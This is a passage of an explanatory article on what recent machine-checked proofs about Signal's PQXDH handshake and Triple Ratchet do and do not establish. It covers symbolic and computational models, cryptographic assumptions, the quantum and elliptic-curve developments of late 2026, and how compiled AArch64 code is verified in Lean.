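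He is better off if he also copied the data on Alice's phone in 2026. The copy contains a root key, so he no longer needs SK, and the quantum computer undoes the Double Ratchet's recovery. Only the secrets from SPQR could then keep him out. According to anoni.net, the proofs show only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet, and don't establish the post-quantum recovery that SPQR is meant to add. Antipov likewise writes that some of the proofs account for a quantum attacker, but that they don't fully confirm post-quantum security. Alice therefore can't conclude from these theorems that messages she sends after such a theft will still be secret in 2045.

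### From terms to bytes

A compiled program has bytes in memory, not terms. Before a symbolic theorem can apply to the program, someone has to define which bytes stand for which term. For example, the bytes that the key derivation function writes during the handshake might stand for the term SK.

The remaining step is to prove that the program follows the abstract protocol. Whenever the program sends bytes, they must represent a term that the protocol would send at that point, and whenever it accepts bytes, the protocol must accept the corresponding term. If the program didn't check Bob's signature, it would accept prekeys that the protocol rejects, and this part of the proof would fail.

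Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their results as the first to connect protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. But as anoni.net notes, when the program calls its encryption function, the proof relies on a specification of how that function should behave rather than on the code that implements it.

The correspondence between bytes and terms can fail however strong the cipher is. The pairs ("ab", "c") and ("a", "bc") are different terms, but if a program writes the parts end to end, both become "abc". An attacker could then get Bob's phone to read a message differently from how Alice's phone wrote it. Programs prevent this by adding each part's length or using parts of fixed size. Bhargavan and colleagues raised a possible confusion of this sort, between elliptic-curve and post-quantum keys, in their 2024 analysis of PQXDH.

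The attacker's bytes also need an interpretation as terms. In the symbolic model, the attacker can send only terms that he can derive, but a real attacker can flip one bit of a ciphertext and send the result. A specification of authenticated encryption can cover this case by stating that decryption fails whenever someone has altered the ciphertext. If the correspondence between terms and bytes is badly chosen, a theorem about terms could be true even though the actual bytes are unprotected.

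Other researchers have connected symbolic models to real programs differently. Nasrabadi (2025) presents CryptoBap, a framework for verifying the security of protocols directly on machine code for RISC-V and for ARMv8, the processor family that introduced AArch64. Reasoning about protocols at this level was therefore not new in November 2026, and Chaudhuri and colleagues claim to be first at something narrower. Said and Morio combine models of Signal and WhatsApp with monitoring, which can reveal mismatches between an app and its model in the runs that someone observes but can't rule them out in other runs.

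### Attacks that disappear from the model

If a bug made Alice's phone include the first 27 bytes of a 32-byte key in a message header, an attacker would only have to guess the remaining 5 bytes. That leaves about 1.1 trillion possibilities, which an ordinary computer could try within hours. The symbolic model treats a key as a name, which isn't made of bytes. A researcher could add a function that stands for the first 27 bytes, but the attacker still couldn't derive the key unless the researcher also added a rule for recovering it from them. A proof that ties every outgoing byte to a term might catch this particular bug anyway, because the extra bytes would not match any message of the protocol.

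The model has no probabilities either. A four-digit code and a 256-bit key can both be names, and the attacker can guess neither. In reality, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code on the first try. A symbolic theorem also can't describe an attack that works one time in a thousand, which would be a serious problem for an app with many millions of users.

The symbolic model also doesn't represent weak parameters. In the 1990s, American export rules led companies to sell software with 40-bit keys, which have about as many possible values as the 5 missing bytes above. The term `enc m k` and every proof about it are the same for a cipher with 40-bit keys as for a modern one. The symbolic theorems therefore provide no evidence that Signal's designers chose good ciphers or long enough keys.

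Some attacks use mathematical relations that the researcher left out of the model's rules. The elliptic curve in Signal's handshake has a few special points for which the Diffie–Hellman calculation gives the same result whatever the private key is. An attacker who sends one of them as his public key knows the "shared" secret in advance. This attack doesn't exist in a model that omits those points. Cremers and Jackson added them to symbolic models in *Prime, Order Please!* (2019), so researchers can fix this kind of omission once they know about it. Some relations are much harder to include. Jeanteur and colleagues cite XOR, a common cryptographic operation that combines two strings bit by bit, as a notoriously difficult case.

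Even when an attacker cannot derive a message, he may learn something about it. A ciphertext usually shows roughly how long the message is, so "No" looks different from a long reply. If a cipher always turned the same message into the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could tell that Bob had given the same answer twice. Some symbolic definitions cover whether the attacker can distinguish two runs of a protocol, which would catch the repeated answer, but they can't measure a small statistical difference between two sets of ciphertexts.

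### Why researchers use the model anyway

The usual defense of the symbolic model is that many protocols fail because of their logic. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a well-known authentication protocol in 1978, and Gavin Lowe published an attack on it in 1995. If Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest participant, he can re-encrypt her messages for Bob, trick her into helping him answer Bob's challenge, and convince Bob that he is Alice. A stronger cipher would not have prevented this attack. Lowe fixed the protocol by adding Bob's name to one of the encrypted messages.

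The attack that Cheval and colleagues found on Signal's published Double Ratchet code also exploited a logical flaw, by putting an empty value where a public key belonged. EconoTimes reports that DeepMind's team put two old bugs back into test programs, and each violated a symbolic theorem. According to Antipov, one bug made the program keep an insecure session state and the other interfered with the check of a public key when two parties reconnected. Checking a program against the symbolic theorems can therefore reveal at least some mistakes in how it stores sessions and checks keys, which are unrelated to the strength of a cipher.

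Assuming perfect cryptography also makes it easier to study a powerful attacker. Because a few rules describe each primitive, a researcher can let the attacker join any number of conversations and steal keys at any moment. In the computational model, the researcher has to bound the attacker's chance of success at every step and show that the total stays small. The difference is larger for an attacker who has a quantum computer. The symbolic model needs only one more rule, but a computational proof has to use arguments that remain valid against such an attacker, and some standard arguments do not.

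### When a symbolic proof carries over to bits

For years, symbolic and computational analysis developed mostly separately. Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway connected them in *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (2000). They replaced each ciphertext that an eavesdropper can't decrypt with a blank box. Their theorem states that if two messages look the same after this replacement, no efficient program can tell the corresponding bit strings apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

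Suppose Bob answers `enc yes k` or `enc no k`. Both become the same box, so by the theorem an eavesdropper can't tell which answer Bob gave. But "yes" is longer than "no", and most real ciphers reveal the difference. Abadi and Rogaway therefore required a cipher that hides the length of the message. It must also hide whether two ciphertexts contain the same message or use the same key.

They had to exclude key cycles too, the simplest of which is a key encrypted with itself. A good cipher can be modified to output its key unencrypted whenever the message is that key. The modified cipher still passes the standard security test, in which an attacker chooses messages without knowing the key, because the attacker would have to guess the key to trigger the flaw. But a protocol that used this cipher to encrypt a key with itself would publish the key, even though the symbolic model treats `enc k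 k` as being as safe as any other ciphertext.

Abadi and Rogaway's result covers an attacker who only listens and messages that use only one kind of encryption. Later researchers, among them Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2003) and Micciancio and Warinschi (2004), proved similar results for attackers who interfere with messages. Each result covers only certain primitives under certain conditions. In many of them, the attacker has to choose at the start which participants to control, while an attacker on Signal can wait and steal a phone in the middle of a conversation. Backes and Pfitzmann showed in 2005 that no such result can hold in general for the usual symbolic treatment of XOR when the attacker is active.

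Researchers have also begun to check such translations in Lean. A paper listed by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) formalizes symbolic cryptography, computational cryptography and the translation from one to the other. Its extended example is circuit garbling, a technique for computing with private data, which has little in common with a messaging protocol that runs for years and has to survive thefts.

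Chaudhuri and colleagues also proved some of the guarantees in the computational model, and for those, Signal users don't have to rely on the symbolic proofs when the attacker has a conventional computer. But according to anoni.net, the computational theorems consider only such attackers, so the secrecy of the handshake against a quantum computer depends on the symbolic proof. Concluding that the eavesdropper of 2045 can't read Alice's test result also requires assuming that the real post-quantum scheme and key derivation function are close enough to the perfect ones in the model.

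## The theorems that assume hard mathematical problems

Nobody has proved that Signal's encryption is hard to break. An attacker with unlimited time can try every key, and there are faster methods for elliptic curves. The best textbook method recovers a private key on Signal's curve, Curve25519, in about 2^126 steps. At a trillion steps a second, that takes more than two billion billion years. Someone may find a faster method. Hutchison (2026), in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*, points out that cryptography depends on problems that nobody has proved hard. People only know that nobody has found a fast way to solve them.

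A theorem in the computational model puts an upper limit on the chance that an attacker with limited computing time succeeds.

### The attacker's advantage

Cryptographers define secrecy in this model through a game. A referee program runs the protocol, with the attacker in control of the network, until Alice's and Bob's phones have completed a handshake. The referee then tosses a coin. On heads it gives the attacker the real SK, and on tails it gives him 32 random bytes. He has to say which he got. His advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

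```
advantage = | P(he says "real", if the key is real)
            − P(he says "real", if the key is random) |
```

An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. An attacker who says "real" for 53% of the real keys and 50% of the random ones has an advantage of 0.03.

Suppose a bug puts the first 27 bytes of SK in a message header. The attacker compares them with the key he is given and says "real" if they match. A random key almost never matches, so his advantage is nearly 1. A proof that the advantage is tiny therefore rules out this bug, even though it leaks only part of the key.

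The game for messages works the same way. The attacker picks two texts of equal length, say "Lunch at one?" and "Lunch at two?", Alice's phone encrypts one of them, and he has to tell which. He knows both texts in advance, so this definition can cover the secrecy of a message that anyone could guess, which the symbolic definition can't. In the authenticity game, which has no coin, the attacker wins if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's that her phone never sent, and his advantage is his probability of winning.

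### Adding up the ways to win

To bound the advantage, a cryptographer changes the game one step at a time until the attacker has nothing to work with, and limits how much each change can matter. A simplified version for Alice's first message looks like this:

| Change to the game | Largest effect on the attacker's advantage |
|---|---|
| Stop if he forges Bob's signature on a prekey | His chance of forging a signature |
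| Replace DH3 with a value he can't know | The advantage of some program against Diffie–Hellman |
| Replace SK and the keys derived from it with random ones | The advantage of some program against the key derivation function |
| Encrypt a row of zeros instead of Alice's message | The advantage of some program against the cipher |

After the last change, the ciphertext does not depend on the message, so the attacker's advantage is exactly 0. The attacker's advantage in the original game is therefore at most the sum of the right-hand column.

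Each entry in that column comes from an argument called a reduction. Suppose the attacker did much worse once SK was random. Then someone could build a program that attacks the key derivation function. The program would take a string that is either the function's output or random, use it as SK, run the rest of the game with the attacker, and check how well he does. So if nobody can attack the key derivation function, the attacker can't do much worse when SK is random.

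Many reductions also weaken the bound by some factor. The program that attacks Diffie–Hellman has one problem to solve and must place it in one of the handshakes. If the attacker chooses a different handshake, the attack doesn't help solve the problem. With *n* handshakes, the program picks the right one with probability 1/*n*, which multiplies the bound by *n*.

This example of a bound uses numbers invented for illustration, not taken from the DeepMind theorems. The game has 2^30 handshakes, about a billion.

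| Primitive | Invented advantage | Multiplied by 2^30 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 2^−90 | 2^−60 |
| Diffie–Hellman | 2^−80 | 2^−50 |
| Key derivation | 2^−100 | 2^−70 |
| Encryption | 2^−100 | 2^−70 |

The total is just over 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion. Nearly all of it comes from Diffie–Hellman, so a better cipher would not noticeably improve the bound.

Suppose someone finds a way to solve the Diffie–Hellman problem one time in a million, or with probability about 2^−20. That term becomes 2^10, and the theorem's bound on the attacker's advantage is 1,024. No advantage can exceed 1, so this bound holds for every protocol, including one that sends messages unencrypted. The proof is still correct, and the attacker may still fail, but the theorem no longer gives Alice a reason to believe the attacker will fail.

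### How to read a bound

In Lean, the conclusion of such a theorem could look like this. The names are again illustrative.

```lean
theorem message_secrecy (A : Attacker) :
    adv A ≤ n * (advSig (B₁ A) + advDH  (B₂ A)
               + advKDF (B₃ A) + advEnc (B₄ A))
```

`B₂ A` is the program that uses the attacker `A` to solve a Diffie–Hellman problem, and the other three programs attack the other primitives. These programs have to be about as fast as `A`. A theorem that only said *some* program `B` has at least `A`'s advantage would be worthless, because a `B` that tries every key has an advantage of nearly 1. Many machine-checked proofs in cryptography don't count steps. They give the programs explicitly, and the reader has to check that each does little more than run `A` once, because the kernel doesn't check this.

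The bound above is concrete, meaning that anyone can evaluate it for actual key lengths. An asymptotic theorem only describes what happens as keys get longer. For a key length of *k* bits, it usually states that the advantage is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/*k*, 1/*k*² and every other inverse power of *k*. An advantage of 2^(−*k*/1000) is negligible in this sense, but for a 256-bit key it is 0.84.

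The keys in a compiled program have fixed lengths, so an asymptotic theorem about libsignal would have to treat it as one of an imaginary family of programs with longer and longer keys. Such a theorem would not give a numerical bound for the program people use. EconoTimes does not say whether the DeepMind theorems give concrete or asymptotic bounds. The conclusion of each Lean statement shows which kind it is, because it contains a formula if the theorem is concrete and a definition of "negligible" if it is asymptotic.

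### An assumption for each primitive

EconoTimes reports that the computational results hold "under stated assumptions about cryptographic primitives" but does not name the assumptions. The table gives the definitions that cryptographers commonly use for primitives like Signal's. It is a guide to reading the Lean statements, but the DeepMind team may have chosen other definitions.

| Primitive | Common assumption | What the attacker should be unable to do |
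|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve key exchange | Gap Diffie–Hellman | Compute *abG* from *aG* and *bG*, even with a helper that tells him whether a guess is right |
| Post-quantum key encapsulation | IND-CCA | Tell the secret in a ciphertext from a random string, even if he can have any other ciphertext opened |
| Signatures | UF-CMA | Sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on any messages he chose |
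| Key derivation | Pseudorandom function, or random oracle | Tell the output from random bytes without knowing the secret input |
| Message encryption | Authenticated encryption | Tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, or make a new ciphertext that the phone accepts |

IND-CCA stands for indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack, and UF-CMA for unforgeability under chosen-message attack. Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* mentions both as typical assumptions for CryptoVerif, a program that helps researchers write computational proofs.

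The helper in the gap assumption represents an attacker's ability to test guesses in practice. An attacker can derive a key from a guessed Diffie–Hellman value, encrypt a message with that key, send it to Bob, and see whether Bob's phone accepts it. So the problem has to stay hard even for someone who can run this test. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Cryptographic assumptions*, from the separate Lean project on PQXDH, describes the assumption this way.

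That project also shows why a reader should check the definition of each assumption in the DeepMind theorems, not just its name. It declares `GapDH_Hard` with Lean's keyword `opaque`, which gives the kernel a name but no definition it can unfold. A theorem that assumed `GapDH_Hard` in this form would be connected to elliptic curves only through the adjacent comment explaining the Diffie–Hellman problem, which the kernel ignores.

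A random oracle is an idealized public hash function that returns fresh random bytes for each new input and the same bytes whenever that input is repeated. The attacker then can't learn anything about SK unless he has given the oracle all of SK's inputs, including Diffie–Hellman values that he is supposed to be unable to compute, so the proof needs only the gap assumption. But a real hash function is a short program that anyone can read, and it isn't random. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed artificial schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found the same kind of failure in a standard method for convincing others that a computer did a calculation correctly. A proof that uses a random oracle is therefore weaker evidence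 than one that doesn't, though many cryptographers still rely on such proofs.

The table lists each primitive separately, but Signal uses the same identity key for signatures and for Diffie–Hellman. In the UF-CMA game, the attacker sees signatures but not the results of Diffie–Hellman calculations with the signing key. An attacker against Signal may benefit from both. Two separate assumptions don't cover this case, so a proof needs either an argument that the two uses don't interfere or one assumption about both together.

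A concrete bound can reveal, for example, how well message encryption protects against forgery. Each encrypted message carries a tag that lets Bob's phone detect tampering, and Signal's message format has long shortened this tag to 8 bytes. A random tag is correct with probability 2^−64, so an attacker who sends a billion forgeries has about one chance in 18 billion that Bob's phone accepts one of them. That is enough protection for a messaging app, but no correct bound on authenticity can be as low as the 2^−100 in the illustration.

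### Four properties

EconoTimes lists four properties that the computational results cover, all for PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet. They use the two games above with different rules about theft. In their usual form, the games are as follows:

| Property | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|
| Message confidentiality | He tells which of two messages Alice's phone encrypted |
| Authenticity | He gets Bob's phone to accept a message that Alice's phone didn't send |
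| Forward secrecy | He tells which message it was after stealing keys that the phones still hold later on |
| Post-compromise security | He tells which message it was after an earlier theft, although the phones have since exchanged fresh secrets |

For post-compromise security, the referee also has to check that the attacker doesn't interfere at the next key update. It records what the attacker changed and when, and does not count a win if he interfered at that update.

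Analyzing the handshake and the ratchets together is harder than analyzing them separately. A proof about the ratchets alone can assume that both phones already share a random key. In a real conversation that key is SK, which looks random only if the attacker hasn't broken the handshake. The attacker also keeps everything he learned during the handshake, such as whether Bob's phone accepted his guesses, and the joint analysis has to account for this information at every later step.

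### Only conventional computers

The computational theorems cover only attackers with conventional computers. A quantum computer would solve the Diffie–Hellman problem quickly, so any bound with a Diffie–Hellman term would be useless against an attacker who has one.

Replacing Diffie–Hellman with key encapsulation would not be enough to extend the proofs to quantum attackers. Some reductions run the attacker, save its state, then rerun it from that point with a different input. This argument can fail for a quantum attacker because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it usually changes it. A quantum attacker can also evaluate a hash function on many inputs at once in superposition, so a proof that models the hash function as a random oracle can no longer simply look up which inputs the attacker queried.

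Cryspen has already dealt with part of this problem for the design of PQXDH, using an extension of CryptoVerif that covers passive quantum attackers, who record traffic and decrypt it later. That proof treats messages as bits, but it concerns a model of the design. The DeepMind team's own quantum result, the symbolic proof of handshake secrecy, is about the program but assumes perfect cryptography, so neither proof covers the program with realistic cryptography.

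### A ratchet the theorems don't rely on

According to the Chinese edition of anoni.net's article *Signal 協定一對一對話的機器檢查證明與美國大陪審團傳票* (2026), the DeepMind proofs show only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet, and they do not prove the post-quantum recovery that SPQR adds.

This is much less to prove. For each message, the phone combines a key from the Double Ratchet with a key from SPQR:

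```
message key = KDF(key from Double Ratchet, key from SPQR)
```

If the attacker can't tell the first key from random bytes, a good key derivation function makes the message key look random too, even if the attacker knows or chose the second key, which comes from SPQR. The argument would also work for a program in which SPQR always supplied 32 zero bytes. That program would be no weaker than the Double Ratchet, but it would have no post-quantum recovery.

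The result is still useful because adding a component to a working protocol can damage it, for instance if the new code leaks a key or lets an attacker put the two phones out of sync. Users who had the Double Ratchet's protection before Signal added SPQR would want to know they still have it.

A proof that SPQR restores secrecy has to assume instead that the attacker knows the key from the Double Ratchet, and show that the message key still looks random because of SPQR alone. This requires an assumption about the key encapsulation scheme, and the key derivation function has to protect a secret in the input that holds SPQR's key. The proof also has to track time, because a fresh secret protects nothing until enough pieces of SPQR's public keys and ciphertexts have arrived, and an attacker can delay this by dropping messages.

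*Triple Ratchet* (2025), by Yevgeniy Dodis, Daniel Jost, Shuichi Katsumata, Thomas Prest and Rolfe Schmidt, does consider this case. It presents a hybrid-secure protocol, meaning one at least as secure as the Double Ratchet against conventional attackers and also secure against quantum ones. The protocol's post-quantum ratchet therefore has to restore secrecy even when elliptic curves offer no protection. The paper proves this by hand. It also identifies a serious flaw in earlier proposals for making post-quantum ratchets use less data, the kind of mistake that careful definitions help to expose.

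Their proof covers more than the DeepMind theorems in this respect but less in others. It is about a design, so it would still hold if libsignal had a programming error. No proof checker has verified it. The paper also proposes a new encapsulation scheme called Katana, which cuts the combined size of a public key and ciphertext from 2,272 bytes to 1,416. Signal's SPQR uses the standard scheme ML-KEM, so the parts of the proof about Katana don't apply to the version on people's phones.

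Cryspen worked with Signal on SPQR from the start of its design through to the code. As a result, the parts of a full proof are spread across a security argument on paper, checked proofs about part of the code, and DeepMind's model of the compiled program. If the attacker has a quantum computer, Alice's recovery from a theft depends on people having fitted these parts together correctly.

### One secret under two public keys

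The exact wording of an assumption can decide whether a theorem is true. In *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol* (2024), Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues found that IND-CCA, the standard assumption about key encapsulation, was not enough for one of the properties they wanted Signal's handshake to have.

Bob's phone publishes many post-quantum prekeys. Suppose an attacker controls the server and has stolen the private half of one prekey (the old prekey) but not of another (the new prekey). He gives Alice's phone the old prekey. It carries Bob's valid signature, so Alice's phone uses it to make the secret SS and a ciphertext. The attacker recovers SS from the ciphertext with the stolen private half. He now wants to put the same SS into a ciphertext for the new prekey and send that to Bob.

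If he can, both phones compute the same SK and the conversation works normally. But Bob's phone treats SS as a secret sent under the new prekey, whose private half nobody has stolen. Even if Bob deleted the old prekey long before, its theft still exposes him. The attacker knows SS, so the handshake has lost its post-quantum protection, and he can read the conversation once he also has the Diffie–Hellman values.

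IND-CCA doesn't rule this out. For example, a scheme that picks a random secret and encrypts it with a strong public-key cipher satisfies IND-CCA, because nobody without the private key learns anything about the secret. But someone who has opened one ciphertext can encrypt the same secret for any other public key. The IND-CCA game doesn't include this situation because it concerns only a key that the attacker hasn't stolen.

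Signal was not vulnerable, because it used Kyber, which the US standards agency later turned into ML-KEM. Kyber computes the shared secret from a hash that includes the public key, so the same random input gives different secrets under different public keys. Bhargavan and colleagues stated the extra property the proof needs and used it alongside IND-CCA. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Protocol bundle* has separate entries for this property of Kyber and for the two phones' agreement on the post-quantum public key.

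Tests could easily have missed the problem, because Kyber behaves correctly. It would have appeared only if Signal had switched to another scheme with an equally good security proof. A DeepMind theorem that assumes only IND-CCA can support the secrecy of SS under a prekey that nobody has stolen, but it can't support agreement on the prekey. A theorem can also assume too much. If it assumes a property that ML-KEM lacks, its proof can be correct but the result won't apply to Signal.

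### How the assumptions stand in December 2026

The assumption about elliptic curves became doubtful within a month of the proofs' publication. In early December the US National Security Agency urged a move to post-quantum cryptography because of "recent discoveries" that affect systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that AI models had found a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic had reportedly known of it since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced it in November. If so, a few people already had reason to doubt one of the usual assumptions about Signal when the DeepMind team published its theorems on 10 November.

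Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that Signal uses Curve25519, a curve with 256-bit keys, and that the discovery does not affect RSA, an older public-key method. The NSA still accepts its 2015 list of approved algorithms as a stopgap where post-quantum methods are unavailable. Wang suspects that attacks on 256-bit curves are expensive but feasible and that the NSA has known this for years, but he offers this as a theory.

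Makers of security software reacted before they had the details. Hutchison reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, changed the default key type in its development version from Ed25519, a signature scheme closely related to Curve25519, to P-384, a larger elliptic curve. The internet company Cloudflare moved its deadline for switching completely to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027. These decisions suggest that the people responsible take the weakness seriously, but a concrete bound requires knowing how much computing an attack on Curve25519 would take, and that can't be learned from the decisions. If an attack costs billions of dollars per key, the Diffie–Hellman term is still small for an ordinary thief, but not for a government with a particular target.

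For Alice and Bob, the consequences depend on what the attacker does:

- **He records the handshake and breaks the curve afterwards.** The post-quantum secret SS should still protect SK. The symbolic theorem about a future quantum attacker is relevant here even if he has no quantum computer. If the DeepMind team modeled him with the usual rule for elliptic-curve keys, it makes no difference what kind of computer he uses.
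- **He can break the curve quickly enough to interfere.** He can then impersonate Bob, just like an attacker who has a quantum computer during the handshake, so authentication and the secrecy of new conversations both fail.
- **He copies Alice's phone and then listens.** Her fresh Diffie–Hellman keys no longer shut him out, and only SPQR can do so. Since the DeepMind theorems don't establish recovery through SPQR, Alice has to rely on the designers' proof and on correct code.

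The computational theorems could offer more in the first of these cases, depending on how the team stated them. PQXDH derives SK from both the Diffie–Hellman values and SS, so a cryptographer can prove two upper bounds on the attacker's advantage, one with a Diffie–Hellman term and the other with a key-encapsulation term. If the theorems include the second bound, a weakness in Curve25519 doesn't affect that bound. If they include only the first, they don't usefully limit the advantage of an attacker who can break the curve.

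ML-KEM is in a better position. It depends on problems about module lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Tangermann reports that Anthropic published several papers raising concerns about methods designed to resist quantum computers. Wang describes a quantum attack on module lattices, announced on 30 November, as "galactic", a term for algorithms that are faster in theory but impractical on any input that occurs in real use. Wang also treats the attack as separate from the discovery about elliptic curves. The attack needs a quantum computer, so it does not weaken the assumption that a conventional computer can't break ML-KEM.

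Suppose an asymptotic theorem assumes that every quantum attack on module lattices takes more than polynomial time as the keys grow. A galactic attack that runs in polynomial time, but would take longer than the age of the universe on the keys Signal uses, would make that assumption false, and the theorem would no longer apply. A concrete bound for the same scheme would hardly change, because its key-encapsulation term depends on what an attacker can do against keys of that size in the time available.

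## The compiled program and the model of the processor

The machine-level theorems are about one file, which Antipov names as libsignal-cli. The proofs cover about 560 KB of code, or 140,000 instructions. The two figures agree because every AArch64 instruction is four bytes long. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, about 46 for each instruction.

### What the harness adds to libsignal

libsignal is a library, so it does nothing until another program calls its functions. In the Signal app, the caller is the app's own code. The DeepMind team used the harness instead. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that they took libsignal and spqr, the separate library that contains Signal's post-quantum ratchet, and compiled them for 64-bit ARM Linux.

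libsignal leaves some jobs to its caller. The caller stores the keys and sessions, and it decides whether to accept an identity key that it hasn't seen before. Suppose a program sends Alice's message before it saves the new chain key, and then crashes. When it restarts, it encrypts her next message with a key that it has already used, and an eavesdropper may be able to learn something by comparing the two ciphertexts. Every libsignal function has returned the right result, but the program has still misused the library. A theorem about the harness therefore depends on the harness's own code as well as on libsignal's, and another program linked with the same library could still make this mistake.

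To use the network, the disk or the screen, a command-line program on Linux must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The system call `read` puts incoming bytes into the program's memory, and `write` sends bytes out. A theorem can therefore treat what the attacker sends as incoming bytes and what he sees as outgoing bytes. The rest of the program's work takes place in memory and in registers, which are small storage cells inside the processor. The attacker doesn't see either unless he steals their contents.

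### Three instructions

Suppose a program numbers the messages in a chain by adding 1 to a counter after each one. That update could compile to three AArch64 instructions. This example is not from the harness.

```
ldr  w8, [x0, #16]    // copy the message number from memory to w8
add  w8, w8, #1       // add 1
str  w8, [x0, #16]    // copy the result back to memory
```

The register `x0` holds the address of the chain's record in memory, and the message number is stored 16 bytes into that record. `w8` is the lower half of the 64-bit register `x8`. The program counter holds the address of the next instruction. If the message number is 6 and the code starts at address 4096, the processor goes through these states:

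| | Program counter | `x8` | Message number in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4096 | anything | 6 |
| After `ldr` | 4100 | 6 | 6 |
| After `add` | 4104 | 7 | 6 |
| After `str` | 4108 | 7 | 7 |

A machine-code semantics is a set of rules for computing each row from the one above. In Lean, a simplified rule for `add` could look like this:

```lean
structure State where
  pc  : BitVec 64                -- program counter
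  reg : Fin 31 → BitVec 64       -- registers x0 to x30
  mem : BitVec 64 → BitVec 8     -- one byte at each address

def add32 (d n : Fin 31) (k : BitVec 32) (s : State) : State :=
  { s with
    pc  := s.pc + 4
    reg := fun r =>
      if r = d then ((s.reg n).setWidth 32 + k).setWidth 64
      else s.reg r }
```

The rule moves the program counter forward by four bytes. It adds *k* to the lower half of register *n*, puts the result in register *d*, and fills the upper half of *d* with zeros. The other registers and the memory stay the same. A full semantics also needs a decoder, because the file stores the instruction as a number, `0x11000508`, which has to be translated into "add 1 to `w8`".

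With a rule for each instruction, someone can prove what all three do together. They add 1 to the message number, unless it is already 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits, in which case it becomes 0. The rest of memory doesn't change. In a model of the protocol, message numbers are usually ordinary whole numbers, which never return to 0. A proof that connects the program to the protocol therefore has to show that the program stops before the number returns to 0, or else add a limit on the number of messages to the theorem's assumptions.

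*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a Lean proof that uses many rules of this kind to reason about a program for RISC-V processors. The proof starts from a detailed model of the processor, in which even one instruction is a long series of register reads, memory events and calculations. For each of 87 forms of instruction, a "bridge lemma" proves that the series has the same effect as a short rule. Thirty of the lemmas are about integer arithmetic and logic, and eleven are about loads and stores. The lemmas also require certain processor settings, such as having interrupts disabled and not translating memory addresses. A mistake in a short rule would do no harm, because Lean's kernel would reject its bridge lemma. If a team instead writes the short rules by hand and uses them as its definition of the processor, nothing in Lean checks them.

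### From instructions to a conversation

A program executes far too many instructions for anyone to treat a whole run like the table above. Researchers prove a statement about each function once and then use it wherever the program calls that function. For a loop, they prove an invariant that each pass preserves. A binary-level guarantee combines these results into one statement about the whole program. It commonly has the following form, again with illustrative names:

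```lean
theorem harness_follows_protocol
    (run : MachineRun harness input output) :
    ∃ p, ProtocolRun p ∧ Represents input output p
```

For every run of the machine code, there is a run *p* of the abstract protocol with corresponding inputs and outputs. The symbolic secrecy theorem covers all runs of the protocol, including *p*. So if the attacker can't derive SK from what he sees in *p*, he can't derive it from the harness's output either.

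The statement requires each run of the program to match a run of the protocol, but the program doesn't have to be able to do everything the protocol allows. A program that exits immediately without sending anything would meet this requirement. A program that crashes whenever Bob replies would also meet it, as long as the crash reveals nothing. This is another reason why a secrecy theorem doesn't guarantee that Alice's messages will arrive.

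In the computational theorems, the attacker's advantage depends on the probability of each output, so showing that a matching run exists isn't enough. One solution is to treat the program's random bytes as another input. If the program and the protocol model produce the same output whenever they receive the same random bytes, each output has the same probability in both.

When the processor model has no rule for an instruction, the modeled run gets stuck, although a real processor would carry on. A theorem about only the steps that the model can take doesn't cover what the real program does after that point. A stronger theorem includes a proof that the program never gets stuck.

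The theorem in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) treats this case explicitly. It concerns a complete Linux program for x86, the instruction set of most PCs. The theorem allows the program to get stuck or crash while the standard C library is starting up, but restricts what the program can have written by then. Every run that reaches the program's main function must end in a specified way.

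### Why the compiler doesn't have to be correct

Rust's standard compiler uses LLVM, a collection of compiler components, to produce machine code. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger et al., 2025) describes arm-tv, a tool that checks whether the AArch64 instructions LLVM produces behave like the code they were compiled from. Berger and colleagues found 45 previously unknown bugs that made LLVM produce wrong instructions, and LLVM's developers have fixed most of them.

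Suppose a bug like this turned the `add` in the three-instruction example into `sub`, which subtracts. The number for `sub` is `0x51000508`, which differs from the number for `add` in a single bit. The message number would then go from 6 to 5. A proof about the Rust source code would still be correct, because the source adds 1, but nobody could prove that the compiled code does.

The DeepMind theorems are about the compiled code, so they don't assume that the compiler is correct. If the compiler had made a mistake that broke one of the proved properties, the proof would have failed. It may have made other mistakes that don't affect those properties. The same file also contains the code for the cryptographic primitives and key generation. The agents proved nothing about that code, so a compiler mistake there would not have made any proof fail.

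The usual alternative is to verify source code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a project to prove that the Rust code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, computes what the cryptographic standards specify. This is hard because code written for speed rarely looks like the algorithm in a standard. It may, for instance, process several numbers with one instruction or postpone part of a calculation. Microsoft has used Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust functions into mathematical functions in Lean. The resulting theorem applies to the program on someone's computer only if both Aeneas and the Rust compiler have translated the code correctly.

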